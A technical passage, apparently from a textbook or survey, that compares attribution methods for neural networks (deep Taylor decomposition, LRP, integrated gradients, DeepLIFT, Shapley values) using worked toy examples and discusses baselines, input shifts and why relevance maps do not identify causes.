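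Hidden layers need a different search direction, because the nearest root may require impossible activations. For the first neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2), the nearest root is (−0.5, 0.5), and no ReLU outputs −0.5. Montavon and colleagues therefore reduce only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value. If those inputs all reached zero, only negative contributions could remain, so the neuron's output must reach zero somewhere along the way. For ReLU(3·x1 − x2), this happens at (2/3, 2). Only x1 has changed, so it gets all the relevance. This method gives the z+ rule, which the short paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* recommends for any ReLU neuron with positive inputs and a negative offset.

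The rule for bounded pixels comes from moving toward the corner of the permitted range where the neuron is least active, while LRP-0 comes from moving toward the origin.

| Rule | Root for the input (1, 2) | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² rule | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| z+ rule | (2/3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Rule for bounded pixels, range 0 to 3 | (0.75, 2.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
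| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| No named rule: raise x2 alone | (1, 3) | 0 | 1 |

Montavon and colleagues proved that the first three rules give consistent maps for their one-layer network, each on the kind of input it was made for. But the last row of the table shows that consistency does not determine how relevance is divided. The point (1, 3) is a valid root with no negative coordinates, and it moves all the relevance from x1 to x2. The roots between (2/3, 2) and (1, 3) give every division in between, and all of these are conservative and positive. More generally, if no weight is zero, moving in the direction vᵢ = rᵢ/wᵢ produces any shares rᵢ that add up to 1, as long as the root stays within the permitted inputs.

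The remaining criterion for choosing a root is nearness, which doesn't lead to the z+ root here. The nearest root, (0.7, 2.1), also has no negative coordinates, so it is still the nearest when only non-negative inputs are allowed. The z+ root is slightly farther away (0.33 against 0.32). Montavon and colleagues explain that searching the whole permitted domain can be difficult, so they search only a line segment that is sure to contain a root. The z+ rule takes the nearest root on that segment, and the segment is chosen for convenience.

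### Relevance in deeper networks

With more layers, a neuron's relevance depends on both its activation and how the layers above process it. Expanding the relevance requires an explicit function that maps the activations below to it. Montavon and colleagues call this function a relevance model.

One option is to train a model to predict the relevance. The min-max model is a small one-layer network of the kind already solved. Its offsets depend on the relevances higher up and can only inhibit, so a pattern in the lower layer counts less if nothing above it responded to a matching concept. The rules then apply as before, and the map is conservative up to the error of the fit. But few people would want to train extra models for every neuron of a network that already took weeks to train.

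The training-free model avoids this with an approximation. If the z+ rule has already explained the layer above, the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a factor:

Rₖ = xₖ · dₖ, with dₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺·Rₗ / Σₘ xₘ·wₘₗ⁺

Pooling layers, which combine the outputs of several neurons, contribute a second factor. The approximation treats these factors as constants. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights, which has the same roots as the original neuron. The constant cancels out of the shares given by the formula for v. A program can therefore apply the simple rules layer by layer without calculating a root. The derivation requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where the pixels may require another rule.

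Montavon and colleagues argue that the factor can be treated as constant because a neuron affects dₖ mainly through the sum in the denominator, which combines so many activations that one of them makes little difference. They also point out that rescaling a whole pool of neurons, or swapping activations within it, leaves the pooling factor unchanged. These arguments make a constant factor plausible, but they don't bound the error from assuming it.

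The two-input network has so few neurons that the training-free model's error is easy to see. The z+ rule gives the first hidden neuron the whole score of 5, so its factor is 5/3, and the model takes its relevance to be (5/3)·h1. Its actual relevance is the score itself, 2·h1 − h2. The two agree at the current activations, but with h2 fixed at 1, the actual relevance has its root at h1 = 0.5, while the model's version has its root at h1 = 0.

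### Digits and photographs

The main experiment used images of 28 × 56 pixels, each showing two handwritten digits side by side. A network had to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Digits from 4 to 9 served as distractors. Montavon and colleagues kept all offsets at or below zero during training, as the theory requires. The deeper of their two networks had two layers of 400 ReLU neurons, and the outputs of the first layer were summed in groups of four.

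They compared deep Taylor maps with sensitivity maps and with whole-network Taylor maps. For the whole-network maps, they settled for expanding around the nearest point where the score fell below a tenth of its original value. All the methods put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. The sensitivity maps also marked the empty border of the image, and the whole-network expansion put spurious relevance on the distractor and left a large part of the score unassigned. The deep Taylor maps were more complete and less affected by the distractor. The trained and training-free relevance models produced maps of similar quality, which is some evidence that the approximation does little harm on this task.

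Montavon and colleagues also plotted total relevance against the score and counted negative relevances. Deep Taylor decomposition did well on both tests, but these results mostly confirm the algebra, because the method's rules guarantee positivity and its training-free version also guarantees conservation.

For photographs, the researchers applied the training-free version to two existing ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without retraining them. These networks have positive offsets, which violate the theory's assumptions, so the researchers treated them as extra neurons that can absorb relevance. They also skipped the normalisation layers in the backward pass. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matchsticks and both frogs in one picture. For sheep against a background of the same colour, and for a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance went to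 the background.

The maps for the two networks looked much alike, and Montavon and colleagues counted this stability across architectures in the method's favour. The similarity is ambiguous evidence. Two networks that recognise the same objects may well use the same pixels, but a method whose output depended little on the network would also produce similar maps.

Montavon and colleagues' supplement compares these maps with LRP under fixed settings, with mixed results. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogLeNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits, so its best settings varied. However, LRP maps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left explaining this advantage to future work.

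### Where the roots may lie

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined whether the theory supports the rules for networks with several layers. Their analysis starts from a limit on where a Taylor expansion is valid. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the network equals a single linear function and a first-order expansion is exact. Across a border the slopes change, and the expansion can be wrong by any amount.

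The two-input network shows the error. The point (−1, 1) is a root, since both hidden neurons are zero there, but the second neuron is off around it. In the neighbouring region where the first neuron is on, the slopes are 2 and 2. Multiplying these slopes by the differences between (1, 2) and the root, which are 2 and 1, gives relevances of 4 and 2. These add up to 6, but the score is 5.

Sixt and Landgraf proved that working neuron by neuron, which was meant to make roots easier to find, doesn't enlarge the area in which they may lie. A valid root must lie in the same linear region as the actual activations. (Roots on the border, such as those in the table, can use the slope from the active side.) A neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, so as a function of the layer below, it has at least all the bends of the network from that layer to the output. Negative offsets don't help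 either, because although they make the score zero at the origin, the slopes there can also be zero, and the expansion then assigns no relevance to anything.

Suppose, then, that the roots do lie in the right region. The next question is whether they move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed within each region, Sixt and Landgraf proved that all the layer-by-layer expansions collapse into one:

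R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. With the origin as the root and no relevance left there, this is gradient times input. With another root, it is the gradient times the distance from that root. Fixed roots are a natural choice, since one would only have to search once per region. But deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient, and with fixed roots it brings the gradient back with more notation.

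The roots of the w² and z+ rules do move with the input. In the table, the z+ root is (x2/3, x2), which shifts whenever x2 does. In one dimension, the relevance of an upper neuron is a slope times a − ã(a), where a is the activation and ã(a) is the root chosen for it. Passing relevance further down requires differentiating this expression, which introduces the factor 1 − ã′(a). If the root moves half as fast as the activation, this factor is 1/2 and halves the slope. If the root moves twice as fast, the factor is −1 and reverses the slope's sign. The theory includes a few recommended directions but does not restrict how the root may move, which gives the user too much freedom. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that, with a suitable choice of root, the theory could be used to justify any explanation.

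Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but each layer of the recursion would then add a higher order of derivative, up to order n in a network of n layers. It is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

Sixt and Landgraf also measured where the roots given by the usual rules lie. They used an untrained network with ten inputs, three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and non-positive offsets. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the roots. Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can have equal gradients too.

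None of the four rules tested (LRP-0, gamma, w² and z+) passed for all its roots. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, so at least 61% lay in a different region. For 13.85% of that rule's roots, the network's output was exactly the same as at the original input, so those roots cannot serve as a reference for the absence of evidence.

Sixt and Landgraf used a small random network only to refute a general claim, and it is enough for that. Their experiment doesn't measure how often roots fall outside the input's linear region in a trained image classifier. They expect the problem to be worse there, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

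### What is left of the derivation

The derivation still holds for a single ReLU neuron, where it is useful because it shows what each rule compares the neuron's current state with. The z+ rule compares it with a state in which the supporting inputs have shrunk until the neuron switches off, while the inhibiting inputs are unchanged. Anyone who thinks this is the wrong comparison has a reason to choose another rule.

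The Taylor argument weakens when it is extended to a whole network. The training-free model requires factors that stay constant all the way to the root, and the measurement suggests that many roots are too far away for that. The z+ rule still gives exactly one map, so the map isn't arbitrary, but Taylor's theorem gives it little support because equally good derivations would lead to other maps. Sixt (2024) concludes in a doctoral thesis that the method is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient times input.

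The method's developers do not seem to have published a direct reply. In a 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon and colleagues had already moved some way from strict derivation. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the overview advises users to inspect the layers of their network and ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable. This advice is sensible in practice, but it leaves the choice of root a matter of taste.

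*AttnLRP* (2024) used the framework to derive rules for attention, which language models use to combine information from different words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) then proved that some of these rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Deriving a rule within the framework therefore does not guarantee that its maps depend only on the function. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the root and how to redistribute the offset as the two core design choices.

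Others have looked for a principle for choosing the root. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a proposal by Kindermans and colleagues to estimate the root from data. They split the input into a signal and a distractor, which should be uncorrelated with the neuron's output, and use the distractor as the root. This narrows the choice, but it depends on statistical properties of the data that can't be determined from the network's weights alone.

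*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) justifies the rules with a game instead of a Taylor expansion. It notes that deep Taylor decomposition derived only the z+ rule, not the general alpha-beta rule. In the game, two players trace routes from the output back to the input. Positive weights let the same player continue, and negative weights pass the turn to the opponent. The players spread their choices over several routes instead of always taking the best one. At one particular degree of spreading, the alpha-beta relevance of each input exactly equals the sum of the weighted routes that reach it, counted as positive or negative depending on the player, times the score.

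This holds for ReLU networks without any root or any assumption about constant factors, so Sixt and Landgraf's objections don't apply to it. But the user sets α and β, which are weights in the game. The theorem describes exactly what each setting computes. It doesn't establish which setting, if any, measures contribution.

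## Measuring relevance against a baseline

Every LRP rule implicitly compares a neuron's current state with a reference state, but users have to work out the root to identify that reference. Other attribution methods use one comparison for the whole network, with a baseline input x′ that the user chooses to represent the absence of features, such as a black image. The method divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. A map is complete if its relevances add up to this difference. If the baseline's score is zero, completeness is the same as conservation.

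### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving from the baseline to the input in a straight line and collecting the gradient along the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

A feature's relevance is its difference from the baseline times the average slope of the classifier's output with respect to that feature, taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The method is complete, meaning that the relevances sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This holds because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change.

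Averaging gradients between the baseline and the input helps when the gradient at the input is uninformative. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although its value is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2, and integrated gradients multiply this by the change in x, which is 2, to give x a relevance of 1.

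In the two-input network, both hidden neurons are active at the points (α, 2α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The slopes are −1 and 3 all along the line, so the map is (−1, 6), the same as gradient times input. The two maps match for every ReLU network without offsets when the baseline is zero, because shrinking the input toward zero doesn't switch any neuron on or off.

A baseline also accounts for the relevance that was missing when h2 had an offset of 1. That network outputs −1 at the zero baseline, so its score of 4 differs from the baseline output by 4 − (−1) = 5. The relevances in the map (−1, 6) sum to 5, so the map is complete.

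The method has two other properties its designers wanted. It is linear, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps. It also assigns zero relevance to any null player, a feature that never affects the output. Both follow from the corresponding properties of gradients, as does the fact that two networks computing the same function always have the same map.

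In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference. They also used the method to find a fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in a molecule received identical relevance despite having different neighbours, which they traced to an architecture that didn't fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs.

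### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the comparison at each neuron instead. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each neuron changes. Under its Rescale rule, the change in a neuron's output aⱼ divided by the change in its sum zⱼ replaces the slope in the chain rule:

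Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ, with mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (Δaⱼ/Δzⱼ) · mⱼ

The multiplier m is 1 at the output, and a single backward pass computes all the others. In the two-input network with a zero baseline, h1's input sum and output both rise from 0 to 3, and h2's both rise from 0 to 1. The ratio of the two changes is 1 for each unit, which again gives (−1, 6).

With one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule agrees with integrated gradients for any baseline. Each hidden neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the rule's ratio of output change to input change equals the neuron's average slope along that line. The two methods can disagree in deeper networks. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function on non-negative inputs, where they simplify to ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1)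 − x2). At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second.

DeepLIFT is always complete, and its maps for networks run side by side add up as linearity requires. But it can give relevance to null players. For example, subtracting the second of these networks from the first leaves a network that always outputs zero, yet DeepLIFT gives its two inputs relevances of −0.5 and 0.5.

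This defect matters, but DeepLIFT takes little compute and can improve on the local gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues tested it on simulated DNA sequences containing short patterns that certain proteins bind to. As the match to a pattern improved, the scores from gradient times input jumped and sometimes gave weak matches too much relevance, while DeepLIFT's scores rose more gradually. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input at choosing pixels to erase, so regions where the network's output is flat may matter little there.

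### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Suppose v(S) is the payoff when only the group S takes part. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders:

Rᵢ = Σ_S |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S without player i, and n is the number of players. When the formula is used to explain a network, the features are the players. With a single baseline, v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values.

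For the two-input network, this takes four scores: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = −1, f(0, 2) = 4 and f(1, 2) = 5. Adding x1 first lowers the score by 1, and adding it second raises the score by 1, for an average of 0. Adding x2 raises the score by 4 if it comes first and by 6 if it comes second, for an average of 5. The map is (0, 5). The relevance of x1 is 0 because its two effects cancel, even though x1 affects the output.

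| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.27 | 4.73 | 5 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), zero baseline | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0 | 5 | 5 |

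Shapley values with a fixed baseline are complete and linear, and they give zero to null players. Their main practical problem is the amount of computation they require. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 players, so a program can only sample a few of the possible orders, and each order requires 10,000 runs of the network.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One of these methods, Deep SHAP, saves time by working through the network's layers as DeepLIFT does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that this shortcut loses the guarantees of Shapley values. For the function x1·x2·x3, with every input at 1 and a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and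 1/2.

### What the uniqueness theorem establishes

For a given payoff function v, the Shapley value is the only division that is complete, linear and symmetric (interchangeable players get equal shares) and gives nothing to null players. Lundberg and Lee present a version for attribution with three conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** the relevances and a constant for the case with no features add up to the score.
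- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets no relevance.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its relevance does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi found an error in the claim that these two conditions, together with missingness, make symmetry redundant. For x1·x2·x3, always adding the features in the same order gives the whole score to the last one. This attribution satisfies all three conditions but isn't the Shapley value.

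Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem, but it still applies only "for a given simplified input mapping", which means that someone has already decided what the network's input looks like when features are absent. Most networks can't run with missing inputs, so the user has to supply v, and each choice has its own unique Shapley values. The theorem settles how to divide the score once v is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi seem to go too far when they say that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result meaningless. But the theorem can't show that v was the right choice. The user also has to choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that choosing between a probability, its log-odds and the final decision can change the signs of the values and which feature matters most.

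Even with a fixed baseline, integrated gradients can give a different map from Shapley values while satisfying the same four axioms. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, which concerns players who are either in or out, whereas integrated gradients also use the values in between. For min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to credit only the smaller input, and they designed a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, that splits the credit equally.

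Sundararajan and Najmi identify two more axioms that separate integrated gradients from Shapley values. Proportionality requires relevance to be proportional to the inputs when a function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients give 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Demand monotonicity requires that raising a feature not reduce its relevance if the function never falls as that feature increases. Integrated gradients violate this for min(x1, x2) with x2 = 1, where raising x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its relevance from 0.9 to 0.

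People who care more about one of these properties thus have a reason to choose one of the methods. The uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients have also needed repair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples to the original claims, and they give four new sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. (A separate impossibility theorem limits what any complete and linear method can reveal about a network's behaviour.)

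### How the baseline changes the map

In the two-input network, changing the baseline matters more than changing the method. With a baseline of (0, 1), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give (0.5, 2.5). With (0, 2), all three give (1, 0), because only x1 differs from its baseline value. Under integrated gradients, the relevance of x1 is −1 with a baseline of (0, 0), 0.5 with (0, 1) and 1 with (0, 2).

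Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, and use a black image for photographs. The first factor in their formula is then zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no relevance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a picture of a killer whale, whose black parts are missing from the map. It also gives a medical example in which the baseline sets a patient's blood sugar to zero. A blood sugar level of zero would then get no relevance, although it would be fatal.

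Any single colour causes this problem for pixels of that colour. The article compares several alternatives:

- A blurred copy of the picture keeps its broad colours but removes detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours then tend to get little relevance.
- The valid image farthest from the original avoids zero differences, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence.
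- Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging the maps over many random baselines reduces this effect.
- Real training images can also serve as baselines, with the maps averaged over many of them. This needs more computation to settle on a stable total.

An average image used as a baseline can also miss relevant features, namely those that match the average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person of average height and weight, for whom both features get zero relevance when the baseline is the mean. The article on image baselines found no best choice. In its removal tests, the blurred baseline did especially well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, so a baseline may score well partly because it resembles the removal method.

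### Correlated features

Averaging over real data requires a further decision, because features are usually correlated. When the features in S are known, the missing ones can follow their observed correlations with the known values or vary independently of them:

- **Observational (conditional):** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with the rest drawn from the data regardless of x_S

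*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional Shapley values equal the average of the Shapley values computed against single baselines drawn from the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version but approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional approximation was right and the observational definition wrong. In their example, the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, and x2 is always an exact copy of x1, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1) the score is 1/2 above average. The interventional version attributes all of this difference to x1. The observational version attributes 1/4 to each input, because learning x2 reveals x1, even though the model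 ignores x2. Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, and on that view x2 has no effect.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten features, but observational values gave relevance to the other seven too. They also noticed that if each of a patient's feature values is unique in the training data, any one of them identifies the patient, so all features get equal relevance whatever the model does. Smoothing the data reduces this problem, but it is unclear how much to smooth.

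The interventional version has a different weakness. Because it breaks correlations between features, it evaluates the network on combinations that may never occur. The network's behaviour on these combinations may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice between interventional and observational values depends on the use. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values, one at a time, starting with those an explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings. This was nearly inevitable because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. In a second test, they simulated a drug response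 that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse model tends to use only some of the genes in a correlated group, and here the observational values identified more of the 40 genes.

The interventional version is better suited to mapping what a network does, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most applications that aim to explain the model itself. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

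### The constant-shift test

The meaning of a baseline can also change unnoticed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with the same weights, changing only the offsets in the first layer to cancel the shift. For a shift m, each offset b becomes b − w·m, where w is the corresponding weight vector. The two networks have identical outputs and gradients for corresponding pictures.

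The gradient maps were therefore the same, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients produced the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image, set to the lowest pixel value in the data. So did a version of deep Taylor decomposition that estimates its root from the data.

In the two-input network, replacing x1 with u1 = x1 + 1 and adjusting the offsets to match gives h1 = ReLU(u1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(3·u1 − x2 − 3). The input (1, 2) becomes (2, 2), and the score is still 5. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients now give (1.5, 3.5) instead of (−1, 6), so the first input changes from evidence against the output to evidence for it.

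This happens because the numbers (0, 0) now stand for a different input, (−1, 0) in the old coordinates. If the baseline moves with the data, to (1, 0), the map is (−1, 6) again. In the digit experiment, zero meant a blank background before the shift and a picture full of ink afterward. Sundararajan and Najmi state the matching requirement as an axiom that relevance must stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change in the model, the input and the baseline together. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline both satisfy it. The test is therefore a strong argument against treating zero as a neutral default, but a much weaker one against baselines in general. It is a stronger objection to gradient times input and LRP-0, because their comparison with zero is built in.

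Kindermans and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit the problem. Shifting the data by a checkerboard pattern changed even the maps with a black baseline, since the lowest pixel value no longer corresponded to a blank picture. With a shift built from a hand-drawn cat, several methods produced maps of a digit that visibly contained the cat. People would notice the cat in an image, but a similar distortion could go undetected in audio or text, where they can't check a map by looking at it. Normalising the data can undo these shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it wouldn't cover every transformation.

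### The case for choosing a baseline

Defenders of baselines reply that explanations need a comparison anyway. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and note that gradient times input already uses zero as its reference without stating it. On this view, the maps (−1, 6) and (1, 0) are both correct for the same network because they use different baselines, and naming the baseline tells the reader which map to expect.

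Sundararajan and Najmi give an example where this freedom is useful. A rejected loan applicant can get a high school diploma but can't become younger. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no relevance, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They concede that users then have to choose the baseline and understand how it affects the result. Where no baseline is clearly better than the others, they suggest averaging over random ones. This makes the explanation depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it replaces a specific comparison with a mixture of many.

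## Why dividing a score is not explaining its cause

Once someone has chosen a baseline and a method, arithmetic determines how a score divides among the features, but people who look at a relevance map usually want to know more than that. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, and the map assigns much of the relevance to a hospital's watermark in the corner. A doctor might draw several conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that erasing the watermark would lower the score, that some neurons in the network detect watermarks, or even that something at that hospital gives people pneumonia.

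### Four questions about one prediction

| Question | For the X-ray | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score divide among the features? | How much of the score does the method credit to the watermark? | The network, the X-ray, a reference and a rule for dividing; the rest is calculation |
| What would the network output if a feature changed? | Would the score fall without the watermark? | The network's output for the altered X-ray |
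| Which internal steps produced the output? | Did some neurons detect the watermark and raise the score for "pneumonia"? | Weights and activations, together with interventions on the activations |
| What in the world causes the label? | Does anything connected with the watermark make patients ill? | Experiments in the world, or data combined with defensible causal assumptions |

The effect of a change is unusually easy to test in a network. A program can run the same X-ray through the network with and without the watermark, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The user only has to decide what to replace the watermark with.

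Internal steps are harder to establish, even though a program can read every weight and activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about these steps using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Associations are at the bottom, the effects of interventions are in the middle, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case, are at the top. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher rung. In their example, a language model's activations predict whether it will refuse a request, but may not cause the refusal, because something in an earlier layer could drive both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal, but they may not be the only mechanism.

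A relevance map is even less of a guide to causes in the world. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the body of a car with the highway behind it. Both help a network to recognise cars in photographs. If the network relies on highways, erasing one lowers the score for "car", even though the highway doesn't cause the label. *FADO* (2026) constructs five small causal systems in which SHAP values can differ from the effects of real-world interventions.

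### The argument that a map answers only the first question

The argument has four premises:

1. A map depends only on the network, the input, the chosen output, and the method with its settings.
2. It contains one number per feature.
3. The same map can go with different answers about the effects of changes, the internal steps, or the causes in the world.
4. If different answers go with the same map, the map alone can't show which answer is right.

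A relevance map by itself shows only how the score divides among the inputs. Drawing any further conclusion from it requires an extra assumption, for example that the network is roughly linear near the input.

Relevance maps do not seem able to identify causes in the world. If two worlds produced the same pictures with the same labels through different causes, the same training run would give the same network in both, and every map would be identical.

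Methods differ in how much of a network's structure they use. Integrated gradients depend only on the function that the network computes. With a zero baseline, ReLU(x2) and the earlier network ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) both get the map (0, 2) at (1, 2), although in the earlier network x1 passes through two neurons whose effects cancel. This insensitivity to implementation is often an advantage, but it means the map can't show the network's internal steps.

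LRP works through the network's steps, but the finished map adds together the relevance that reaches each input by different routes. For x1 in the two-input network, LRP-0 adds +2 and −3, and the map shows only the total, −1. Saving the hidden neurons' relevances as well would help, although those numbers are also shares under the chosen rule. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim for a functional understanding of what the network responds to and leave its inner workings aside.

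The effects of changing a feature are the most contested part of the argument, since some attribution methods are themselves built from changed inputs.

### Deleting a feature and nudging it

In the two-input network at (1, 2), the score is 5. The table below keeps x2 at 2 and changes only x1.

| New value of x1 | Score | Change from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | +0.1 |
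| 1.1 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 |

Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score by 1, which suggests that x1 supports the output. Raising x1 slightly also lowers the score, at a rate of 1, which suggests the opposite. A single signed number can't represent both effects. A relevance of +1 matches the effect of deletion but misleads anyone who wants to adjust x1 a little, and a relevance of −1 misleads anyone who wants to delete it. Two numbers would still omit most of the curve, including the fact that doubling x1 lowers the score as much as deleting it.

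The deletion effects also don't add up to the score of 5. Deleting x1 lowers the score by 1, and deleting x2 lowers it by 6 because f(1, 0) = −1, for a total of 7. The two features interact, so the effect of deleting one depends on whether the other is present. A conservative map therefore can't assign both features their deletion effects here, whichever rule produces it.

Two smaller networks make the problem sharper. Their inputs are 0 or 1:

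AND = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

Both output 1 at (1, 1). A feature is necessary for an output if changing that feature alone would change the output (lawyers call this a but-for cause). It is sufficient if its current value guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take.

| At the input (1, 1) | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output after deleting x1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with x1 as the only feature left | 0 | 1 |
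| Is x1 necessary? | Yes | No |
| Is x1 sufficient? | No | Yes |
| Relevance of x1 by integrated gradients or Shapley values, zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a zero baseline, every complete method that treats interchangeable features alike must give each input a score of 1/2 in both the AND and OR networks, because the scores must sum to 1 and the inputs are symmetric. Yet removing x1 would change only the AND network's output. The gradient differs, with a slope of 1 for AND and 0 for OR, but the zero could lead someone to dismiss a feature that guarantees the output on its own.

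*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree, measured by the fraction of circumstances in which each holds. In one example, a model outputs 1 when 0.4·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x3 is at least 0.5. At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.6. Removing x1 changes the decision, while removing only x2 or only x3 doesn't, so x1 is the only necessary feature. But x1 isn't sufficient, because it contributes only 0.4.

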